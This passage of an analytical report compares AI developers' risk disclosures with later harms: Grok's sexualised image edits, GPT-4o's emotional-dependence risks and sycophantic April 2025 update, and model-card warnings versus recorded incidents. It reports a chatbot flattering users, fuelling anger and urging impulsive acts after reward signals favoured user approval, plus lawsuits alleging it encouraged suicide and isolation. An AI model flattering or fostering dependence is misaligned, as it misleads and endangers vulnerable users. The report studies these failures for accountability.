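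The card covered the training data in some detail but included no warning about the illegal images. Its warning was about "adult material", which normally means legal pornography. A product developer who read it would have added a nudity filter, but would have had no reason to search the training data for evidence of crimes against children.

This judgement does not rest only on hindsight. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats, according to a 404 Media article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such material "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". The two researchers who wrote the card could not easily have run the check, because lists of fingerprints are generally available only to vetted organisations, but they could still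 have written that nobody had run it.

### Grok's image editor

The growth of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people) is hard to measure because nobody can count the images that people make with open models at home. The largest recent estimates are for an image editor that posted its output in public. The social network X introduced it on 29 December 2025, using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could alter photos of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

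The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, each estimated how many sexualised images followed.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 11 days |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share of Grok's images that were sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and found 12,995 sexualised ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. The same method gave about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children, but this estimate is based on only 101 images in the sample. If the sample was random, the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 by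 chance alone, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

These figures do not show how many people were depicted against their will. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or invented a person. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an automatically generated incident record, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. If only a tenth were non-consensual, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days. The New York Times found that Grok's output in those few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

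X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that an image could remain available at its own web address after the post was deleted.

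### What X and xAI had published beforehand

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. None of the three annual reports X has produced under the law mentions Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle found that the reports treated the protection of children mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. This focus on children as users makes it easy to overlook children whose photos other people upload.

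Vergnolle examined how Grok and X were connected. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. X could argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company, but her argument is persuasive for the image editor, which people used on X and which published its results there.

Neither Vergnolle nor the regulators mention any assessment of the editor that xAI published before the launch. The company appears to have given safety a low priority. Vergnolle notes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post, and that a press release had advertised a "spicy mode" for Grok's video generator.

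### The investigations and lawsuits

Britain and the EU are investigating whether X properly assessed the risk and whether it controlled it. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), one question is whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified users see pornography. The case remains open, and Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

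Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The British inquiry can therefore cover the platform that spread the images but not the company that built the tool.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the law required X to send a special risk report before deploying any Grok function with a critical impact on X's risks, and the Commission is examining whether X did so. It wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but as of early December 2026 it had not announced a decision on whether X broke the law.

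CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reported that California had also opened an inquiry. Several countries blocked Grok, at least temporarily. In lawsuits, plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on child abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". In December, Vergnolle still described both claims as accusations.

### Who should prevent a foreseen misuse?

X initially held users responsible. In early January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this. The user chooses the victim, writes the prompt and may know whether the person agreed, which the software cannot tell from a photo. People can also make fake nudes with ordinary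 photo editors, which hardly anyone wants to ban. And a strict filter will block some legitimate pictures, such as medical illustrations.

But using a photo editor takes some skill and time for each picture, while Grok's users only had to type a few words. At CCDH's estimated average of 190 sexualised images a minute, no police force could have pursued every user. X and xAI could have intervened at a single point, because every request went through their systems. X announced its block on edits of real people 16 days after the launch, so a similar block was probably feasible before launch. Rombach and Esser had listed something close to this misuse more than three years earlier, so it was hardly a surprise.

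The block did not fully solve the problem. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the Grok platform. It is therefore still necessary to punish users, but that is a poor reason to launch without safeguards.

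The EU has since divided the responsibility between users and providers. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans the use of AI to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans AI-generated child abuse material. Users break the law if they make such images deliberately. Providers break it if they market a system for that purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

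This test depends on what a developer could reasonably have foreseen, so a developer that names a misuse and does nothing about it has supplied evidence against itself. Leaving the misuse off the list would not help. When regulators judge which corrections are reasonable, they must also consider how a provider distributes its system, and the text mentions open-source releases. A provider that cannot recall its model may have fewer ways to correct misuse later, so the safeguards it builds in before release matter more.

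The ban came into force on 2 December 2026, but its effect is uncertain. A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The rule on adults excludes partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts, so it would probably not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures, including the one of Sweden's deputy prime minister that Engadget described.

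### Verdicts

The Stable Diffusion card counts as only a general prediction of sexual deepfakes because it listed impersonation, demeaning images and sexual content separately, and its line on sexual content concerned the consent of viewers rather than the people shown in the images. The Grok images are not evidence for or against the card because another company's system produced them.

| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Document | Verdict |
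|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people made without their consent | Version 1.5 became the most popular model for explicit images; no count of those showing real people | Stable Diffusion model card, 2022 | Foreseen in general terms |
| Child abuse images in the training data | More than 1,000 found in part of LAION-5B | Stable Diffusion model card, 2022 | Missed |
| Grok turning photos of real people into sexual images | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images within 11 days; share without consent unknown | X's annual risk reports | Out of scope |
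| Child abuse images spreading on X | About 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children, by CCDH's estimate; legal status of each not established | X's annual risk reports, one of which rated the risk low | Foreseen in general terms |

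## ChatGPT, flattery and emotional dependence

Rombach and Esser listed deliberate misuses of Stable Diffusion, while OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, described a risk to people using its product normally. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a section on users who treat the model as a person and come to rely on it emotionally. The company had tests and limits for several other risks, but not for this one. Dozens of users and families have since sued, alleging that ChatGPT made people dependent, deepened their delusions or encouraged suicide.

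### What OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, about three months after it put the model into ChatGPT. The card focused on a newer feature, spoken conversation. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had also evaluated text and images and found no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models.

The evidence on attachment was limited. More than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model between March and June, covering many topics, including anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as human. During early testing by this group and its own staff, OpenAI noticed language that might suggest a bond with the model. It gave one example, "This is our last day together", but did not say how many there were. It thought such remarks appeared benign but showed a need for more research into what might happen over longer periods.

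OpenAI did explain how dependence might develop. Someone who formed a social relationship with the model might feel less need for human company, which could help lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships. A model that completed tasks and remembered personal details could create "over-reliance and dependence", and a humanlike voice might increase the risk. The company said it intended to study emotional reliance further, but it set no date and did not say what finding would make it change or delay a product.

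*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had already warned that people might place too much trust in humanlike chatbots, even when they knew they were talking to software. It classed this as an anticipated risk whose likelihood needed further analysis. OpenAI still deserves some credit for raising overreliance, since few model cards mention it.

### Risks with a test and a threshold

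OpenAI treated four kinds of risk much more formally, under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. The table compares them with emotional reliance.

| Risk | How OpenAI tested it | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 172 competition tasks, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, no college tasks and 1% of professional ones | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions with help from the internet or the model | Too little extra help to raise the rating | Low |
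| Political persuasion | Compared the model's effect on people's opinions with that of human writers and speakers | Text beat the human version in 3 of 12 comparisons; voice was less persuasive than humans | Borderline medium |
| Acting autonomously | 100 attempts at tasks such as setting up a copy of an AI model | No complete successes | Low |
| Emotional reliance | No formal test | A few remarks by testers | None |

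If a model was rated "high" on any of the first four, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium. Emotional reliance was not rated, so it could not have triggered this rule.

This priority is defensible, because a biological attack could kill many people, whereas the remarks OpenAI had noticed looked harmless and no standard measure of attachment existed. Two months later, Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024) argued in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* that humanlike behaviour in AI systems was common but understudied, and that researchers needed better tools to measure it.

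Such a tool soon appeared in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and three competitors in conversations of several turns. Relationship-building was the most frequent kind of humanlike behaviour in all four, and each validated the user in more than half of its messages. The test measures the models' behaviour, not its effect on people. But OpenAI also knew how to follow people over time, since its study of persuasion by voice had more than 3,800 participants and surveyed opinions again a week later. It could have asked a similar group about attachment.

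### How the April 2025 update became flattering

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update involves further training, which scores the model's answers with several "reward signals" and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

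Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 9 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal carries 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 8.0 to 5.8. If it carries only 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5, so the change in weights alone teaches the model to flatter.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but some were more worried about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to check. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to decide whether the testers' unease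 outweighed the good results, and it chose to release the model.

The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and users will probably give high ratings to the same kinds of answers that people approved of during training. It also looks at how much people use the model. A user who was becoming dependent would use it more, which OpenAI could easily mistake for success.

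The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public accounts of the episode.

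In that account, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second, more candid account on 2 May, it admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and said the decision to launch was "the wrong call". It also wrote that it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. Even if true, this is a weak excuse, because less than nine months before the update the company had described how people might become attached to the model.

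OpenAI did not update the system card to cover the new behaviour. It writes system cards for "big new launches", and it did not announce this change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Similarly, ArriveCAN's assessment described an earlier version of the app than the one that sent the mistaken orders.

### What the promised research found

By then, OpenAI had carried out the further study it promised. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. The researchers also ran a 28-day trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Speaking to ChatGPT by voice had mixed effects, which depended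 on how people felt at the start and how long they used it.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as voice or text, but participants largely decided how long to spend on it, so the trial does not show that heavy use causes dependence. Long conversations may make people dependent, or people who are already lonely may have longer conversations. Both could also be true, with each making the other worse.

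In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

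These groups may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total. The figures also do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Only the problem in the middle row could not exist without the product. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in a crisis, and without a comparable group of non-users, nobody can tell how many would have been in the same state anyway.

The low percentages also help explain why a small trial doesn't reliably protect users. Suppose OpenAI tests an old and a new version on 10,000 people each, and 15 users of the old version show signs of dependence, compared with 20 users of the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the company would have little reason to worry. But if the increase is real, the new version would add 400,000 people showing signs of dependence among 800 million users.

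*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found experimentally that short videos presenting AI models as companions could lead people to believe that the models had emotional and cognitive capacities. The videos also had some effect on how much people relied on the models. These results support the first part of OpenAI's reasoning, that people who see a model as humanlike may relate to it differently, but they do not show that people become ill or isolated as a result.

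Some users clearly became attached. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined the protests when OpenAI moved people from GPT-4o to a newer model. Some users mourned a companion, and one compared the change to "meeting a new person". Their words closely resemble the remark about a last day together that OpenAI had considered benign. The study looked at people who protested, so it can't show how common such attachment is, and sadness at losing a product is not necessarily a sign of harm. Some users described the model as emotional support they needed.

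*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, concludes that they matter more when someone relies on a chatbot heavily or exclusively, or has no other support. This is plausible and fits the findings on heavy use. But the review describes part of its analysis as conceptual and says it does not offer experimentally established predictors of dependence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

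Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, the first case of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement before his safety.

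The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that Raine began by using ChatGPT for homework, that his use grew dramatically over several months, and that the number of self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. These are the claims of one side in a lawsuit.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that Raine had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, broken its terms of use and obtained information elsewhere.

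His earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious objection to any simple account of the cause, but they do not settle whether ChatGPT made things worse, which is much harder to judge from a single case. The 100 referrals show that the safeguard often worked, but also that the software received many signs of danger while the conversations continued.

The flattering April update cannot have contributed to Raine's death, because he died two weeks before its release. If a court finds the product defective, the defect must have been in an earlier version.

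### Why long conversations are hard to test

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by promising, among other things, stronger safeguards for long conversations. A longer conversation gives a safeguard more chances to fail, even if it works equally well throughout. If it handles 99 percent of dangerous messages correctly, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent over 10 such messages and more than 99 percent over 500. A test that scores each answer separately would show the same 99 percent success rate in both cases.

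Failures are unlikely to be independent. A model that has agreed with someone for weeks may be less likely to start disagreeing, particularly if it has access to earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The user also changes, so a reply that would be harmless to a stranger may matter a great deal to someone who has stopped confiding in anyone else.

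OpenAI tested GPT-4o in conversations of several turns before launch, but the outside testing programme lasted only about four months, and testers were unlikely to develop the kind of dependence that takes months of private use. OpenAI was therefore right to say that the effects needed study "over longer periods of time", but it then released the model to hundreds of millions of people before learning what those effects were.

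### The later lawsuits

In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' (Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). The lawyers who made the request alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependence through several features. Most of these have some parallel in the card.

| Feature named by the plaintiffs | What OpenAI had written in August 2024 |
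|---|---|
| Memory that stores intimate details | Remembering key details could create dependence |
| Humanlike mannerisms that convey empathy | Humanlike conversation could strengthen attachment |
| Constant availability that can replace human relationships | Users might feel less need for human contact |
| Sycophancy that affirms the user's emotions | Only that the model was "deferential", in letting users interrupt it |

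The plaintiffs go further than OpenAI, claiming that the company intended the dependence. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The card does not warn about delusions.

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026. They were still pending. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would shield the company from the stricter rules on defective products. That question is unresolved. In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*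 (2026). The ruling does not establish what caused the deaths.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

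The system card could help either side in these cases. It shows that OpenAI knew in 2024 that people might become dependent on its model. OpenAI could reply that it disclosed the risk publicly, but the warning was near the end of a long technical document that teenagers using ChatGPT for homework and their parents were unlikely to read.

### What OpenAI tests now

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour. It also said it would block launches based on testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. Following that policy in April would have stopped the update.

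OpenAI's system cards have included a sycophancy score since GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company added results on emotional reliance that October. Developers can now compare models on both, which the 2024 card did not allow. But the scores measure how a model responds in test conversations, and give little indication of how many people will depend on it after six months. To find out whether the scores predict harm, OpenAI would have to compare them across successive models with the share of users who later show signs of dependence, which it already estimates.

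The existing lawsuits are a poor test of the new measures. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the first group of coordinated cases arose from GPT-4o. A more recent case may be more informative. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, nearly a year after OpenAI promised the new tests. According to Focal News, his father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he said he was thinking of suicide. If a court accepts this, it will be evidence that the newer tests missed something important or that the company released a model despite their results.

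### Verdicts

The table leaves out the deaths and delusions alleged in the lawsuits because nobody has yet established that ChatGPT caused them. If courts find that it did, the delusions will be a harm that OpenAI did not predict in the card. OpenAI predicted the suicides in general terms at most, since it mentioned self-harm only as one kind of harmful content that testers had tried to obtain.

Dependence counts as foreseen even though OpenAI had no measure of how likely it was.

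| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users becoming emotionally dependent on the model | Signs in about 1.2 million users a week, by OpenAI's estimate; linked to heavy use, but cause not shown | GPT-4o system card, August 2024 | Foreseen |
| Voice making emotional reliance worse | Mixed effects in a 28-day trial | GPT-4o system card, August 2024 | Not borne out |
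| An update that flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive acts | OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and withdrew the update within days; number of people harmed unknown | GPT-4o system card, August 2024 | Out of scope |

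## Risks in model cards compared with recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers listed in hundreds of thousands of model cards with harms reported in the news. It is the most direct statistical comparison of the two so far. Developers wrote mainly about bias and technical failures, and seldom about fraud and other deliberate misuse, which made up more than a fifth of the recorded incidents.

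### How the researchers counted warnings

In July 2024 the researchers downloaded every model card on Hugging Face. They searched the cards for sections on risks, using terms such as "limitations", "bias" and "misuse". Very little remained after they excluded empty and copied sections.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 |
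| Cards whose risk section had any substance | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing copies | 2,672 |
| Different risks in those cards | 2,863 |

They used the language model GPT-4o for most of the reading:

1. GPT-4o picked out each risk and rewrote it in a short standard form, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". On a sample of 50 cards, its results agreed with those of human readers 90 percent of the time.
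2. It sorted each risk into one of seven categories. The researchers ran this step three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. GPT-4o agreed with human readers on 84 percent of a sample of 50 risks.
3. Two of the researchers merged similar risks by hand.

The study used the AI Incident Database for actual harms. Contributors send the database news reports, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. In January 2025 it held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 reports. The study used the MIT AI Risk Repository for researchers' views and for the seven categories. The repository then listed 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74.

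### Developers' warnings, researchers' risks and recorded incidents

The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies. In their text, Rao and colleagues do not give researchers' exact shares for the two largest categories, but the other five categories leave about 40 percent for those two combined.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
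| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40%, with system failures | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The two kinds of harm that developers warn about most account for 81 percent of their warnings and 51 percent of recorded incidents, so most of their warnings are about kinds of harm that do occur. The incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll.

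The gap between model cards and recorded incidents is largest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 percent of incidents, including the use of deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer of a video generator warned that the model "outputs realistic faces" but did not mention how people might misuse them.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use. This seems too strong for researchers, because malicious use makes up 17 percent of the risks in the repository, compared with 22 percent of incidents. Researchers fall further short on misinformation, whose share of the risks in the repository is less than half its share of incidents.

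Classification errors cannot explain the developers' gap. GPT-4o and the human readers disagreed on 16 percent of the sampled risks. Even if all of those were warnings about malicious use that GPT-4o had misclassified, the developers' share would rise only from 4 to 20 percent. Smaller differences are less certain, partly because the categories overlap. A deepfake of a politician selling a fake investment is both fraud and misinformation, but the researchers had to choose one. In a pilot of only ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models sorted incidents into the seven categories about as consistently as two human experts did.

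Many of the warnings were also too vague to be useful, such as "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Others were precise, for example that a model handled texts longer than 128 tokens (word fragments) badly, or had "biases toward anime female characters". In the table, vague and precise warnings count equally.

### Empty and copied risk sections

An earlier study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Developers described how they trained the model in 74.3 percent of the cards, but described its limitations in only 17.4 percent. Rao and colleagues applied their own method to the same cards, so the two years can be compared.

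| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| With a risk section | 17% | 14% |
| With at least one actual risk in it | 13% | 2% |
| With a risk section not copied from another card | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Average length of those sections | 883 characters | 760 characters |

Rao and colleagues emphasise the fall from 17 to 14 percent, but their counts imply that the share of cards with an actual risk fell much more. They give two different totals for the 2022 risk sections, so the 13 percent could be as high as 16, which barely affects the comparison. In 2024, 52,983 cards contained only the standard template's unanswered request for information about risks, probably because software created the cards automatically. Liang and colleagues had already found that such software wrote about 85 percent of the sections on environmental impact.

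The decline is less alarming than it looks because the number of cards that described actual risks more than doubled, from about 4,200 to 9,700. The cards without them may also belong mostly to little-used models. In 2022, only 39 percent of the 100 most downloaded models with cards had a section on limitations, but that was more than twice the overall rate. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later checked 100 cards and found that roughly 60 percent listed unsuitable uses, while more than 90 percent gave the model's architecture. That sample is too small to show much about the whole site.

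Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took only about 40 minutes to write. Weekly downloads then rose by 29 percent in one batch of models, but there was no clear effect in the other. A developer who wants people to use a model may therefore have a small incentive to document it, though these results do not show that the risk section in particular attracts users.

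Developers often copy a risk section because they have adapted someone else's model. The copy may well be accurate, since a model built on a biased one can inherit its bias, but it isn't a new assessment of the risks. Rao and colleagues defend counting the copies by pointing out that the same harm can also appear in many news reports. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the database's editors had already merged 4,406 reports into 869 incidents. The researchers counted every copy of a warning, but they counted each incident only once, however many reports described it.

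It is hard to tell how much this copying matters. Rao and colleagues report that discrimination makes up 44 percent and system failures 37 percent of both the 2,863 distinct risks and all 37,401 mentions. Either copying hardly changed the mix, or they used one set of figures for both.

The kinds of risk that developers mentioned also changed between 2022 and 2024. Discrimination overtook system failures as the most common category, and misinformation fell to a third of its earlier share. The shares for malicious use and for privacy and security rose fourfold and sixfold, probably because more models could process or produce images. However, both increases started from small counts, as the 2022 catalogue contained only 474 different risks. If malicious use was 4 percent of the 2024 catalogue after a fourfold rise, it was about 1 percent in 2022, or roughly five risks. Privacy and security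 would have started from two or three.

### Why matching proportions do not mean correct forecasts

Rao and colleagues compared the risks in a whole collection of model cards with a whole collection of recorded incidents. They did not check whether a particular model's card named the harm that model later caused, so the five verdicts don't apply to their results. If four developers each published a card with one warning, and each model then caused one harm, the four warnings could match the four harms as a group even if no card named the harm its own model caused.

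| Hypothetical model | Warning in its card | Harm it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Bias | Fraud |
| Voice generator | Fraud | Leak of private data |
| Medical transcriber | Leak of private data | Wrong output |
| Job application sorter | Wrong output | Bias |

Each category makes up a quarter of the warnings and a quarter of the harms. The proportions match perfectly, yet all four forecasts failed.

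The mix of warnings can also differ from the mix of harms even when developers predicted every harm. Suppose each of the four cards had named the right harm, and other developers had then made 96 harmless variants of the job application sorter and copied its card for each. Bias would make up 97 of 100 warnings but only one of four harms, so developers would appear too focused on bias.

The model cards and the incident database also cover different systems. About 62 percent of the models on Hugging Face are language models, whereas systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, according to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies the database's records. The developer of a program that sorts film reviews has no reason to warn about deepfakes. Some of the gap in malicious use between cards and incidents may therefore reflect which models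 people upload to Hugging Face rather than developers failing to foresee misuse. Many incidents also involve products such as search engines and robots, whose makers may not have published a card there.

The warnings also did not necessarily come before the incidents. More than nine in ten of the cards appeared after October 2022, while the database includes incidents from years earlier. Someone writing a card in 2024 could have learned from those earlier incidents but could not have predicted them.

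The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that developers seldom write about deliberate misuse, even for some models that people could easily misuse, though Stable Diffusion's model card does list several misuses.

### How harms reach the database

Incident records are also distorted. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database as unrepresentative because journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, contributors submit only a small fraction of what journalists publish, and nearly all of those reports are in English.

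The editors' interests also affect which incidents the database contains. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database's roundups, looked into fake videos around an election in Kosovo in 2026 and then worked backwards through older local coverage. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 25 incidents in the category of political influence, and 14 of them concern Kosovo, judging by their titles. He warns against reading such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs in a country. His search usefully preserved events that the international press had ignored, but it also raised Kosovo's share of the incidents.

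Slow harms are the hardest to capture. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the database defines an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months seldom appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of dependence, yet the database might record this as one incident or none. The 2 percent share for overreliance is probably too low, and the 7 percent share of risks that researchers devote to it may be closer to the truth than the incident count suggests.

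Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm, because each entry counts once regardless of how many people it affects. In one entry from 2026, scammers tried to cheat a Florida couple with a fake image of their missing puppy. In another, Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations.

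Even an accurate count of incidents would not show which systems are dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the count depends on how often people report harm, how widely a system is used, and how often each use goes wrong. If the use of voice generators doubles, the number of scams may double even though the generators are no more harmful. In MIT's tracker, fraud's share of incidents grew every year from 2021 to 2025, and malicious use is now the largest category. More scams, more users and more interest from journalists could each have contributed to that rise. If developers' warnings have not changed since July 2024, the gap that Rao and colleagues measured has widened.

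### Matching companies with their own incidents

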